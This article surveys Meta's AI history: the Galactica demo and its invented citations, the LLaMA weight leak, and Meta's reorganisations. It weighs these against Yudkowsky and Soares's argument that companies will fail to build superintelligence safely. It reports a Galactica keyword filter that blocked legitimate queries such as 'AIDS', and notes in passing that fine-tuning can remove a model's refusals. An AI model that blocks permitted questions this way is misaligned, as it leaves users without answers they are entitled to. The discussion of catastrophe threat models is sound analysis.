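# Meta's AI safety episodes, from Galactica to the companion chatbot guidelines

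## Meta's AI groups and the argument from a company's conduct

Meta Platforms, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a large developer of artificial intelligence. It has run an AI research laboratory since 2013, it has released a family of language models under the name Llama, and since 2023 it has offered chatbots inside its apps. (A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce more text.) Three episodes from this work come up often when people argue about how careful AI companies are:

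- November 2022: Meta put a demo of Galactica, a language model for science, on the web and took it down after three days.
- March 2023: Someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a general-purpose language model that Meta had been sharing only with approved researchers. Soon anyone could download them.
- August 2025: The news agency Reuters disclosed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and withdrew those passages.

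Many critics care about these episodes because of the harm to users or to public information. People who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe also treat them as a forecast, and ask what a company that mishandles a chatbot will do with a machine smarter than its own engineers. Following that argument requires a few technical terms and some knowledge of who was in charge of what at Meta.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hallucination

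A language model consists mostly of numbers. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) explains that engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, and a fairly simple algorithm then adjusts them repeatedly as it works through trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Nobody can read 500 billion weights and work out what they do, as a programmer can with lines of ordinary software. Developers therefore learn what a model does mainly by running it, and a fault can stay hidden until someone enters a prompt that triggers it.

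The weights are also a file, which anyone who has it can copy. When Meta offers a chatbot or a web demo, the file stays on Meta's machines, and Meta can filter the answers, change the model or switch it off. An open-weight release lets anyone download the file and run the model without Meta, which cannot recall or repair the copies. Meta and much of the press call this "open source", though in its stricter sense that term also covers the training code and information about the training data. LLaMA began somewhere between a web demo and an open-weight release, since researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights.

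Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Thousands of questions with good answers can turn a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Other examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

Hallucination is fluent output that states falsehoods or cites sources that do not exist. It comes from training, where a model learns which words are likely to come next. An invented reference with a plausible title and authors is a very likely string of words. Kraus mentions hallucination as a fault chatbots still had at the end of 2025.

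### Who ran what at Meta

The oldest of the groups is FAIR, which started in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, and is now called Fundamental AI Research. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the group and ran it until 2018, then became the company's chief AI scientist. People often speak of FAIR as LeCun's lab, which is accurate about its origins and outlook but less so about its management, since Joelle Pineau was leading the group when LLaMA came out.

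Galactica and LLaMA both came from Meta's research side. The small Papers with Code team built Galactica. The team had begun with an independent website that matched machine-learning papers to their code and results, and joined Facebook's AI organization in 2019. FAIR's own researchers built LLaMA.

The chatbots came from a different group. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set up a product group for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) at the end of February 2023, three days after Meta announced LLaMA. Ahmad Al-Dahle led the group, called GenAI, and reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. GenAI took over the later Llama models and built both the Meta AI assistant and the AI characters, which are chatbot personas that Meta or its users make and that people often use for companionship. The rules that Reuters disclosed were titled "GenAI: Content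 Risk Standards".

Meta reorganized its AI groups several times in 2025. In May it replaced its GenAI division with two teams, which Capital Brief lists with FAIR as Meta's main AI groups before the summer. Connor Hayes led the products group, and Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations, which continued to develop Llama. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) On 30 June Zuckerberg moved both teams and FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang, previously head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. In the memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg wrote that developing it was "coming into sight".

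Wang reorganized the division in August, barely a week after the Reuters disclosure. A unit called TBD Lab, which Wang leads directly, took charge of the large models, alongside FAIR and separate units for products and infrastructure. The reorganization eliminated AGI Foundations, which, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, executives had criticized after Llama 4's lukewarm reception. LeCun and Rob Fergus, then the heads of FAIR, now reported to Wang. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors were mostly waiting for better products that would sell more advertising, and saw superintelligence as a means to that.

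In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division and spared TBD Lab. Wang explained that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster*). LeCun has since left and is executive chairman of another company, AMI Labs, according to a biographical note in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Wang was still chief AI officer in October 2026 (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). By early September 2026 Meta had also launched Muse, which Albergotti (2026) describes in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* as a new family of open source models and an assistant.

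In June 2023 LeCun said at a Meta event that the idea of people stumbling into an uncontrollable superintelligence was "just preposterous" (Fortune, 2023). That attitude can explain Meta's conduct only if it reached the people who made the decisions. LeCun was close to those people in the cases of Galactica and LLaMA. But the chatbot rules came from a product organization in which he managed nobody, so the explanation there has to involve Zuckerberg, who oversaw both groups, or the company's general culture.

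### The pessimists' argument

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The best-known pessimists, who think such a catastrophe very likely, are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Part of their case is the claim, known as civilizational inadequacy, that companies and governments will predictably fail to take the care that advanced AI requires. Yudkowsky gave an early version of it in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), saying that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and probably would not start to. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic by April 2022, writing in a post quoted by Kraus that humanity was not going to solve the problem "or even try very hard".

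Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has laid out the inference from conduct as a formal proof, and neither rests it on Meta in particular. But their writings contain every step of it:

1. Building a superintelligence safely takes unusual care, and takes it on the first attempt.
2. Companies show in easier cases how much care they are able and willing to take.
3. The easier cases have gone badly.
4. So the necessary care will be missing when a company builds a superintelligence.

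The first premise rests on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. Engineers usually learn by failing. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) grants that people could probably align a superintelligence (get it to act as its makers intend) if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But once a system can kill everyone, people can't try again after a serious mistake, and tests on weaker systems may not reveal faults that appear only in stronger ones.

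Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) lists things that have to go right inside the first organization to build AGI. Its teams have to care about alignment in the right way. Its bureaucracy has to tell real solutions from fake ones, under great time pressure and despite technical disagreement. Staff have to notice warning signs, and may need a lot of standing in the company before anyone acts on them. The team must not split up and take the technology elsewhere, and must not leak it, by accident or on purpose. MIRI had drawn up a similar standard in 2017, which a colleague, Rob Bensinger, quotes in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). An "operationally adequate" project had to have strong operational security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient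 resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment work. MIRI believed no existing project met all of these conditions.

Care in this sense requires more than good intentions. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use NASA's response to the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed the crew, as a good example. The engineers understood every part of the craft. They could trace the probable cause to silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

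Soares gives the fullest support for the second premise in reply to an objection: a list of ten things that must all go right makes success look very unlikely only if they are independent, and an organization that manages one is more likely to manage the next. Soares agrees that the ability to solve one such problem is evidence of the ability to solve the others, and says this is why failures elsewhere are bad news. Soares's evidence is society-wide, mainly the American government's handling of COVID, with its early ban on private testing. Another page of the supplement, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, discusses companies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out there that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, that Boeing played down known flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, and that both remain giants of their industries. They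 argue that competition rewards cutting corners, so one cannot count on careless firms dropping out of the race. They apply this to AI with a case from July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released a pornographic chatbot companion and won a contract with the US Department of Defense at about the same time.

A third page, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, discusses OceanGate, whose submersible imploded in 2023, killing everyone aboard. The company had fitted sensors to the hull and cited them in response to critics. About a year before the implosion, the sensors detected a lasting change in the hull, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency.

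Meta belongs under the third premise, and Yudkowsky was discussing its AI group before any of the three episodes. In a September 2021 chat, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he expected DeepMind, the leading lab, to reach AGI first, and thought death would be almost automatic once groups on the level of Facebook AI Research could deploy such systems. *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, five months before Galactica, names the same group as an example of large actors whose leaders "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". The complaint was about what Meta's people said, since there was not yet much conduct of this kind to criticize.

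Each episode corresponds to an item on Soares's list. Galactica bears on whether a developer finds a system's faults before the public does, and LLaMA on whether it can keep control of a model it has chosen to restrict. The chatbot rules bear on whether a bureaucracy recognizes a bad decision that is written in a document for staff to read. None of these systems was anywhere near superintelligence, which matters to the argument because they are supposed to be the easy cases.

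Soares says that overturning the conclusion would require humanity to quickly become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. The argument from a company's conduct is also secondary for the pessimists. When a participant in the 2021 chat asked whether the grim outlook was due mainly to technical or to social difficulties, Yudkowsky answered that it was technical. The supplement to the book also puts the technical problem first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no team could build a superintelligence safely with anything like present methods, and that even if one could, a company would almost certainly fumble it, "given the level of competence and seriousness we see today". They extend this to Anthropic, which many people consider the most safety-minded developer. Because their main reason for pessimism is technical, neither a defense of Meta's record nor proof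 that Meta is worse than its rivals would affect it.

The first premise is about the technology, so Meta's record cannot be used to test it. The third premise is the easiest to check. Users' trials of a public demo and outsiders' tests of deployed chatbots show what a product did, but seldom what anyone at Meta knew beforehand. Internal documents and court exhibits can establish what staff knew and approved, but not how often the product behaved that way. The record of a release (who got the weights, on what terms, and what Meta did after the leak) is good evidence of the company's choices but weaker evidence of its reasons.

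The second premise is harder to assess, because a company might be lax about chatbots and strict about anything it believed could kill people. Leaders' public statements and written safety commitments are relevant, since a company would use them to say that it takes more care when the stakes are higher. The grades outsiders give those commitments are relevant too. It would be even better to check whether Meta grew more careful after each episode, and whether companies whose leaders do take existential risk seriously have avoided similar failures.

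## Galactica: what users found in three days of open testing

Meta's Papers with Code team built Galactica because scientists cannot keep up with the scientific literature. In May 2022, they submitted an average of 516 papers a day to arXiv, a site where researchers post work before a journal publishes it. A search engine can only point to papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that a language model could also combine their contents and write a literature review, an encyclopedia article or lecture notes on request. They expected this to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

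### How the team built the model

Galactica comes in five sizes, from 125 million parameters (another word for weights) to 120 billion. The team kept the largest small enough to run on one server of high-end Nvidia chips so that other researchers could use it.

The Galactica team selected its training text, while many language models of the time learned from a huge, barely filtered scrape of the web. The text totaled 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers, though about 40 million of those papers were included only as abstracts. The rest was mostly computer code, Wikipedia, textbooks, and databases of chemicals and proteins. The team filtered one large collection to remove low-impact journals and whole fields whose quality it doubted, including psychology, economics and philosophy.

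Wherever a paper in the corpus cited another, the team put the cited paper's title and first author's surname between two special markers. After training, a user could type a sentence, add the opening marker, and get a reference to go with it. Another pair of markers set off step-by-step working in mathematics problems. The team also mixed questions with answers into the training text, but left fine-tuning the model to follow instructions for later work.

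The results were good for 2022. The largest Galactica model correctly wrote out 68.2% of 434 equations from their names, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, while Google's PaLM, with more than four times as many parameters, scored 8.8%. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, beat both with 33.6%. Chinchilla also beat Galactica in many subjects that depend more on memory than on mathematics, such as college biology (79.9% to 68.8%).

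Taylor and colleagues also tested for bias and truthfulness. One test used pairs of sentences and measured how often a model rated the more stereotyped one as more probable. An unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, GPT-3 67.2% and OPT, an earlier Meta model, 69.5%, though Galactica showed more bias than GPT-3 on age and sexual orientation. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit false answers, the largest Galactica model got 26% right and OPT 21%. The team called Galactica's score low and concluded that better training text would not solve the problem by itself.

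### How a likely reference can be a false one

One of the team's own test prompts was "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the opening citation marker. ResNet is a famous design for image-recognition programs, and the correct completion is "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He". Researchers cite that paper so often that the model has in effect memorized the reference. "Deep" is a very likely word after the marker, "Residual" is very likely after "Deep", and so on to the surname.

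Suppose someone is writing about how cave snails react to sound, and the corpus cites the one relevant paper only once, which leaves little trace in the weights. The program still has to put some word after the marker, so it uses words that thousands of other titles have made likely there, perhaps "Acoustic", then "Responses", then "of Subterranean Gastropods", then a surname that often appears on snail papers. Each word is a sensible guess given the words before it, but the program never checks the title against a list of existing papers, so it may produce a title that nobody wrote, with a real biologist's name attached.

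Training does little to discourage a model from making up facts. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022) points out that a model that does this can still predict its training text well.

The team had measured the problem before the launch. For an appendix to the paper, it asked a 6.7-billion-parameter version to name the source of each of 1,705 machine-learning methods, and sorted the answers by how often the corpus cites the correct paper.

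| Times the corpus cites the correct paper | Correct reference | Invented reference | Other wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| 5 to 9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| 25 to 49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 37.9% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

In a similar test on data sets, the model invented 62.5% of its references when the corpus cited the correct paper once. When the team replaced titles with code numbers, the share of invented references for methods cited once fell to 3.5%, but the model found the correct paper only 1.8% of the time. The team kept titles, which produced correct references more often, and noted the trade-off.

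The largest model was more accurate. It named the right paper for 51.9% of machine-learning concepts and 69.1% of concepts from other fields, and correctly filled 36.6% of the gaps where the team had removed a reference from a real paper. The best search program the team compared it with scored 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2% on the same three tests. Unlike Galactica, though, a search program picks from an index, so even its wrong answers are papers that exist.

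The public demo's "temperature" setting made matters worse. Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had turned it up to 0.7. Temperature controls how often the program picks a word other than the most likely one. Some variety makes prose read better, but a title has to be right in every word, so the team was accepting less accurate citations in exchange for better prose. If the program picked the right word nine times in ten, it would get a ten-word title entirely right only about a third of the time (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). The odds are better for real titles, since the last words of a famous one are almost certain once the first few are in place.

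### From launch to withdrawal

Meta put the demo on the web on Tuesday, 15 November 2022, and encouraged everyone to try it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), the company advertised that Galactica could summarize papers, solve math problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. LeCun tweeted the same day that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" from a typed prompt.

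Within hours, scientists were posting Galactica's mistakes. Users found that it made up papers and sometimes credited them to real people. It wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. In *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) asked the demo for an article about the newspaper and got one that falsely described it as having started out in print. They also described how another user got Galactica to write papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, including a review of studies in which glass supposedly helped pigs gain weight. The same user had it write about the benefits of antisemitism. When the blog AI Weirdness prompted it for the number of spacecraft flybys of Pluto, Galactica credited a single probe with 17, although there has been only one flyby.

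Galactica also refused some reasonable requests. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that a computer scientist, Willie Agnew, got nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS" because a filter blocked these words. A scientist therefore could not ask about AIDS, but someone who avoided the filtered words could get hateful encyclopedia-style text.

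Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew well. His trial is stronger evidence against the model than the crushed-glass papers, because the user behind those papers asked for nonsense. Black reported, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." He expected such text to slip into real scientific submissions, where it would be hard to detect. Enric Domingo, a machine-learning engineer whom Silicon Republic quoted, first praised Galactica as an interesting way to explore a new topic, partly because it gave sources, but after more testing suspected that the sources were inaccurate.

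Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, 17 November, according to Vice. Because of this timing, accounts differ on how long it lasted. CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022) and Gizmodo say two days, which is roughly the time that had passed. MIT Technology Review says three, which is the number of dates on which the demo was up.

The Papers with Code team announced the withdrawal in a tweet, which *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces. The team thanked people for trying the demo and for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason. LeCun said, "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

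The tweet added that the models remained available to researchers, but anyone can still download the weights. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, offers the largest version on its page *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* under a license that forbids commercial use. In mid-2026 the page showed 701 downloads over the previous month. The withdrawal therefore protected casual visitors who might have trusted what they read, but it did little to stop anyone with the hardware from mass-producing fake papers.

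### What the critics and the defenders said

Critics accused Meta of ignoring known flaws and overselling the tool. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that people still did not grasp that "in principle such things can’t work the way we hype them up to". Shah added that big companies would keep launching such systems because they could and because they feared someone else would do it first. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out that the risks of language models were already well understood. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, objected to the word "reasoning", which it counted 34 times in the paper, and saw no reasoning in the output users got from the demo.

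Dan Hendrycks, who had led the creation of MMLU and MATH, told CNET that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He suggested that researchers probe their models for such hazards before release.

The Galactica team had found the model's main fault, measured it and published the numbers, so the charge that Meta ignored known flaws needs some refining. In the model card, a fact sheet released with the weights, the team warned that Galactica was "often prone to hallucination", especially on less-cited topics, and advised against using it in products without safeguards. The paper described a way of checking that output is correct as critical for any real application, and listed it under future work. This matters for the pessimists' argument because Galactica was supposed to be evidence on whether a developer finds faults before the public does. Meta did find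 this fault first, but it wrongly thought that warnings would be enough.

In a November 2023 statement, which the programmer Willison (2023) reposted, Taylor wrote that the team of eight, far smaller than others in the field, had been overstretched and "lost situational awareness", and had released "a base model without checks". The demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination, and the team assumed that people would take them in good faith and look at the model "warts and all". The team also wanted to learn what scientists would ask, for use in later training. "But yes we should have known better," Taylor conceded.

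Talking to Lambert later, Taylor defended the project more firmly and called the criticism "obviously overblown". Language models were not a priority at Meta in 2022, and the team wanted to be first, ahead of OpenAI, which had perhaps 200 people. A premature demo looked like a quick way to catch up. Taylor admitted that the team had probably taken much more risk than it should have, and that it had known the public might not be ready for something like Galactica from Meta in particular.

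In the same interview, Taylor recalled that Meta's leadership had earlier stopped the team from hosting other people's models because it was concerned about legal risk to the company. The danger that people would believe a false scientific article does not seem to have prompted a similar review.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, gave a milder account in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Pineau said Galactica was a research project with a "low-key release", and that people wrongly expected a product that would write their papers for them. Meta pulled the demo to avoid misleading anyone into using it that way. Pineau accepted the company had "probably misjudged" expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use.

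That is hard to reconcile with the launch, when LeCun, Meta's most famous scientist, told the public on the first day that Galactica would generate a paper. Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific literature. The TruthfulQA scores slightly support this, but the team measured invented references, the fault that caused the uproar, only in its own model, so they can't be compared across models.

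Pineau's explanation of the withdrawal may not be complete either. Taylor told Lambert that people would be astonished if they knew the true reasons, and that he wasn't sure he could talk about them. Without more detail, his remarks are only a reason to treat any account of the decision as provisional.

According to Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, LeCun defended Galactica by pointing out that people had long worried about the misuse of language models and that it largely had not happened. Ng himself supported the researchers, thought their technical work impressive, and asked for less vitriol. But he saw a risk of large-scale fakery and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo, perhaps with a trial for a limited group. He also gave the team credit for responding quickly.

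### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after Meta took the demo down. ChatGPT too stated falsehoods with confidence, a problem that OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement and called "challenging" to fix. ChatGPT stayed online, and VentureBeat cites an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users within two months.

Part of the difference lies in what the companies had promised. Meta offered Galactica as a better way to find scientific knowledge, so people compared it with a search engine, where an invented source is a serious failure. ChatGPT was a general conversation program, and a user who wanted a poem or a draft email had less reason to care about invented sources. Taylor makes a similar point about the comparison with search, and thinks the chat format did much to win people over. He doubts that a better model or fine-tuning on human ratings,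 which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, would have saved Galactica.

Both Ng and Taylor also blamed Meta's reputation. Ng noted that Stability AI, a much less known company, had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. He did not think this unfair, since a company's record matters and a large company can reach far more people with a product. Taylor said that people in 2022 still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and that language models were never going to succeed at a company with that reputation.

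It is impossible to know which of these mattered most. But the comparison with OpenAI weakens the common inference that Meta must have been unusually careless because it had to withdraw its model. If it is careless to give the public a program that makes things up, OpenAI did so on a vastly larger scale and never stopped. This is consistent with pessimists' claim about AI companies in general, but it makes it harder to single out Meta.

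The episode seems to have made Meta more cautious, at least for a while. LeCun later cited the reaction to Galactica when someone asked why researchers had to apply for access to LLaMA.

### Later criticism from the study of science

*Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025), published in the journal *AI and Society*, makes three arguments about the case. One is that the gap between Meta's promotion and the demo's output comes from the way the model works. Another is that language models cannot perform strong abduction, which means coming up with a new hypothesis that would explain the facts, and so cannot automate that part of science. Galactica, a small project from 2022, is weak evidence for a claim about all language models, which should be tested on later and much stronger systems.

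Their third argument applies even if the model makes no errors. If scientists find their reading through one model, whoever controls it can steer what they read, and they will make fewer of the chance finds that often lead to discoveries. The Galactica team had a similar worry. It had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to suggest citations as people wrote, and Taylor told Lambert that the main fear was making much-cited papers even more cited. Taylor and colleagues found that the bias toward popular papers shrank as the model grew, but the largest version still had some. Two days of strangers typing in prompts could not have revealed this effect, because each suggested reference may be good and the distortion appears only across thousands of them.

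### How often, and with what harm

Users proved that Galactica could produce convincing false science and attach real people's names to it, since one example is enough to prove that. Their posts can't be used to estimate how often it happened, because people shared the funny or alarming answers, nobody counted the dull correct ones, and many prompts were attempts to make the model look bad. Even Black's trial, which came closest to the intended use, relied on questions chosen by one expert.

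The team's own figures are still the best available on how often Galactica made errors. But its counts of invented references cover only machine learning and come from a model much smaller than the largest one. They may also understate the demo's error rate, because the demo ran at a raised temperature. To measure that rate, Meta would have needed specialists to check a random sample of answers from its logs.

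There is even less evidence on harm. Black's warning was a prediction. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) observed that comparable models were already open to everyone and that the expected flood of fake news did not seem to have arrived. It added that scientists without Galactica might turn to general models that were even less accurate. Neither side had counted cases of harm, and fake papers that get past reviewers are hard to count. Two days was also very little time for a false article to mislead anyone who would act on it. Downloaded copies have been around for years, but they run on other people's machines, where Meta cannot see how they are used.

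## LLaMA: how the weights leaked and what followed

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, three months after it took down the Galactica demo, and this time it offered no public demo. Researchers had to request the weights through a form, and Meta approved requests case by case under a license that ruled out commercial use. A week after the announcement, the weights leaked and anyone could download them.

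### The model and the decision to share it

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The team trained the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion tokens, from a collection about 13 times the size of Galactica's. More than 80% of the LLaMA collection came from web scrapes, and the rest from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. The team used only publicly available text, partly so that it could share the models openly.

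A developer pays to train a model only once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. The team therefore trained fairly small models, which are cheaper to run, for much longer than was usual. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times its size, on most tests (46.9% to 43.9% on MMLU, for example), and it ran on a single GPU. The largest model was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, though it trailed both on MMLU.

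The LLaMA leak mattered more than the free availability of Galactica, whose largest version needs a whole server of high-end chips. People could already download large general-purpose models such as BLOOM, but Touvron and colleagues judged that none was competitive with Chinchilla.

Touvron and colleagues also tested LLaMA for toxic language, stereotypes and falsehoods. The largest model wrote more toxic text than the smaller ones, even when the prompt asked it to be polite. It answered 57% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 28% for GPT-3, but the team warned that it was still likely to hallucinate. None of the tests covered deliberate misuse, such as fraud or writing malware. The team conceded that its tests were not enough to understand the risks fully.

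Five anonymous sources told The New York Times (2023) that Meta's legal and policy teams objected to releasing LLaMA when LeCun's researchers in Paris had it nearly ready, under the name Genesis. The teams reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and warned that people might misuse the model and Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, said that an open approach could attract regulators. LeCun had long argued for openness because outside researchers would improve Meta's technology and help it catch up. Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly after ChatGPT, and Meta went ahead. It gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access.

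### The leak

On Friday, 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it on to others. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly.

Someone then asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's GitHub page, where Meta had posted the code. They did this through a pull request, a change that anyone can propose and the page's owner can accept or refuse. Analytics India Magazine gives its title as "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", apparently a dig at Meta's application form. A commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted that the request had been open for days and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt, though neglect would explain the delay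 just as well.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the leaker was an unknown person whom Meta had given access. Analytics India Magazine adds that the leaker forgot to remove the identifying code Meta had included to trace leaks. But others may have got the weights another way. When The Verge asked Shawn Presser, a researcher, whether he had downloaded them from 4chan, he said he got them from Facebook, according to a transcript of the interview he posted under the name shawwn.

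If Meta did mark its copies, it could perhaps find the leaker, but it could not undo the leak. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains that a developer can at most work with the sites that distribute a model to stop further downloads. A takedown notice works on a website with an owner and an address, but a torrent has no central copy to delete, and one surviving copy is enough to restart the sharing.

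By 13 March, ten days after the leak, people had reported running the smallest LLaMA model on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. Willison collected these reports in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. The Raspberry Pi took ten seconds per token, so it was more a demonstration than a useful tool.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

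In Meta's first response, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from the Office of Senator Hawley, reproduces their letter in full. The senators called the protections around LLaMA "seemingly minimal" and wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". They said Meta should have known that the model would spread. They asked nine sets of questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had sent takedown notices, and why it had given researchers the weights instead of letting them use the model on Meta's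 own machines.

The senators accepted that outsiders with full access to a model can find and fix weaknesses, and that closed AI could entrench a few large companies. But they objected that Meta had released LLaMA in the name of safety research with little sign that it had considered who else would use it.

Some of their evidence was weaker than it looked. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA wrote it. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be an assistant that refuses some requests, whereas the main LLaMA models had only learned to continue text. The comparison shows that Meta released LLaMA without such safety training, but not how much that training would have helped after the leak, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune it away.

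The claim about risk assessment also needs qualifying. The New York Times reported six months later that Meta's lawyers and policy staff had raised the danger of misuse before the release, and that executives had argued about it. The senators were right that Meta published no risk assessment, and an internal argument doesn't amount to one. The objections also seem to have been as much about regulators and blame as about harm to anyone. Even so, some people at Meta did foresee trouble, and the larger problem was that they lost the argument.

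Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, but told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Supporters of open models criticized the senators. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted by the R Street Institute, called the letter a threat to open source and said makers of closed software would be glad to see such competition go away. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was rebuilding LLaMA's training data from public sources, called the safety worries a "panicked response", according to HeySoCal.

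About a week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use. Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported that the new model was free for research and business use.

### Security failure or release policy

Meta sent the complete LLaMA weights to thousands of people it did not employ and relied on them not to share the files. The leak was therefore not a typical security failure, in which an intruder gets hold of something the owner was trying to keep.

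Rough arithmetic shows how little that could achieve. If each of 4,000 recipients had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing the file, the chance that none would share it would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. Meta may not have approved all of them by 3 March, but even with 700 recipients, the chance of a leak would be about 50%. Nobody knows the true odds for each person, and the 100,000 requests suggest interest well beyond people writing academic papers.

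Zuckerberg also discussed the license on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2023. He said that releasing the model for research obviously meant it was out there, but that companies knew they were not supposed to put it into commercial products. He thought reputable companies had generally respected this. The license therefore worked fairly well as a commercial restriction, but it could not restrain an anonymous 4chan user.

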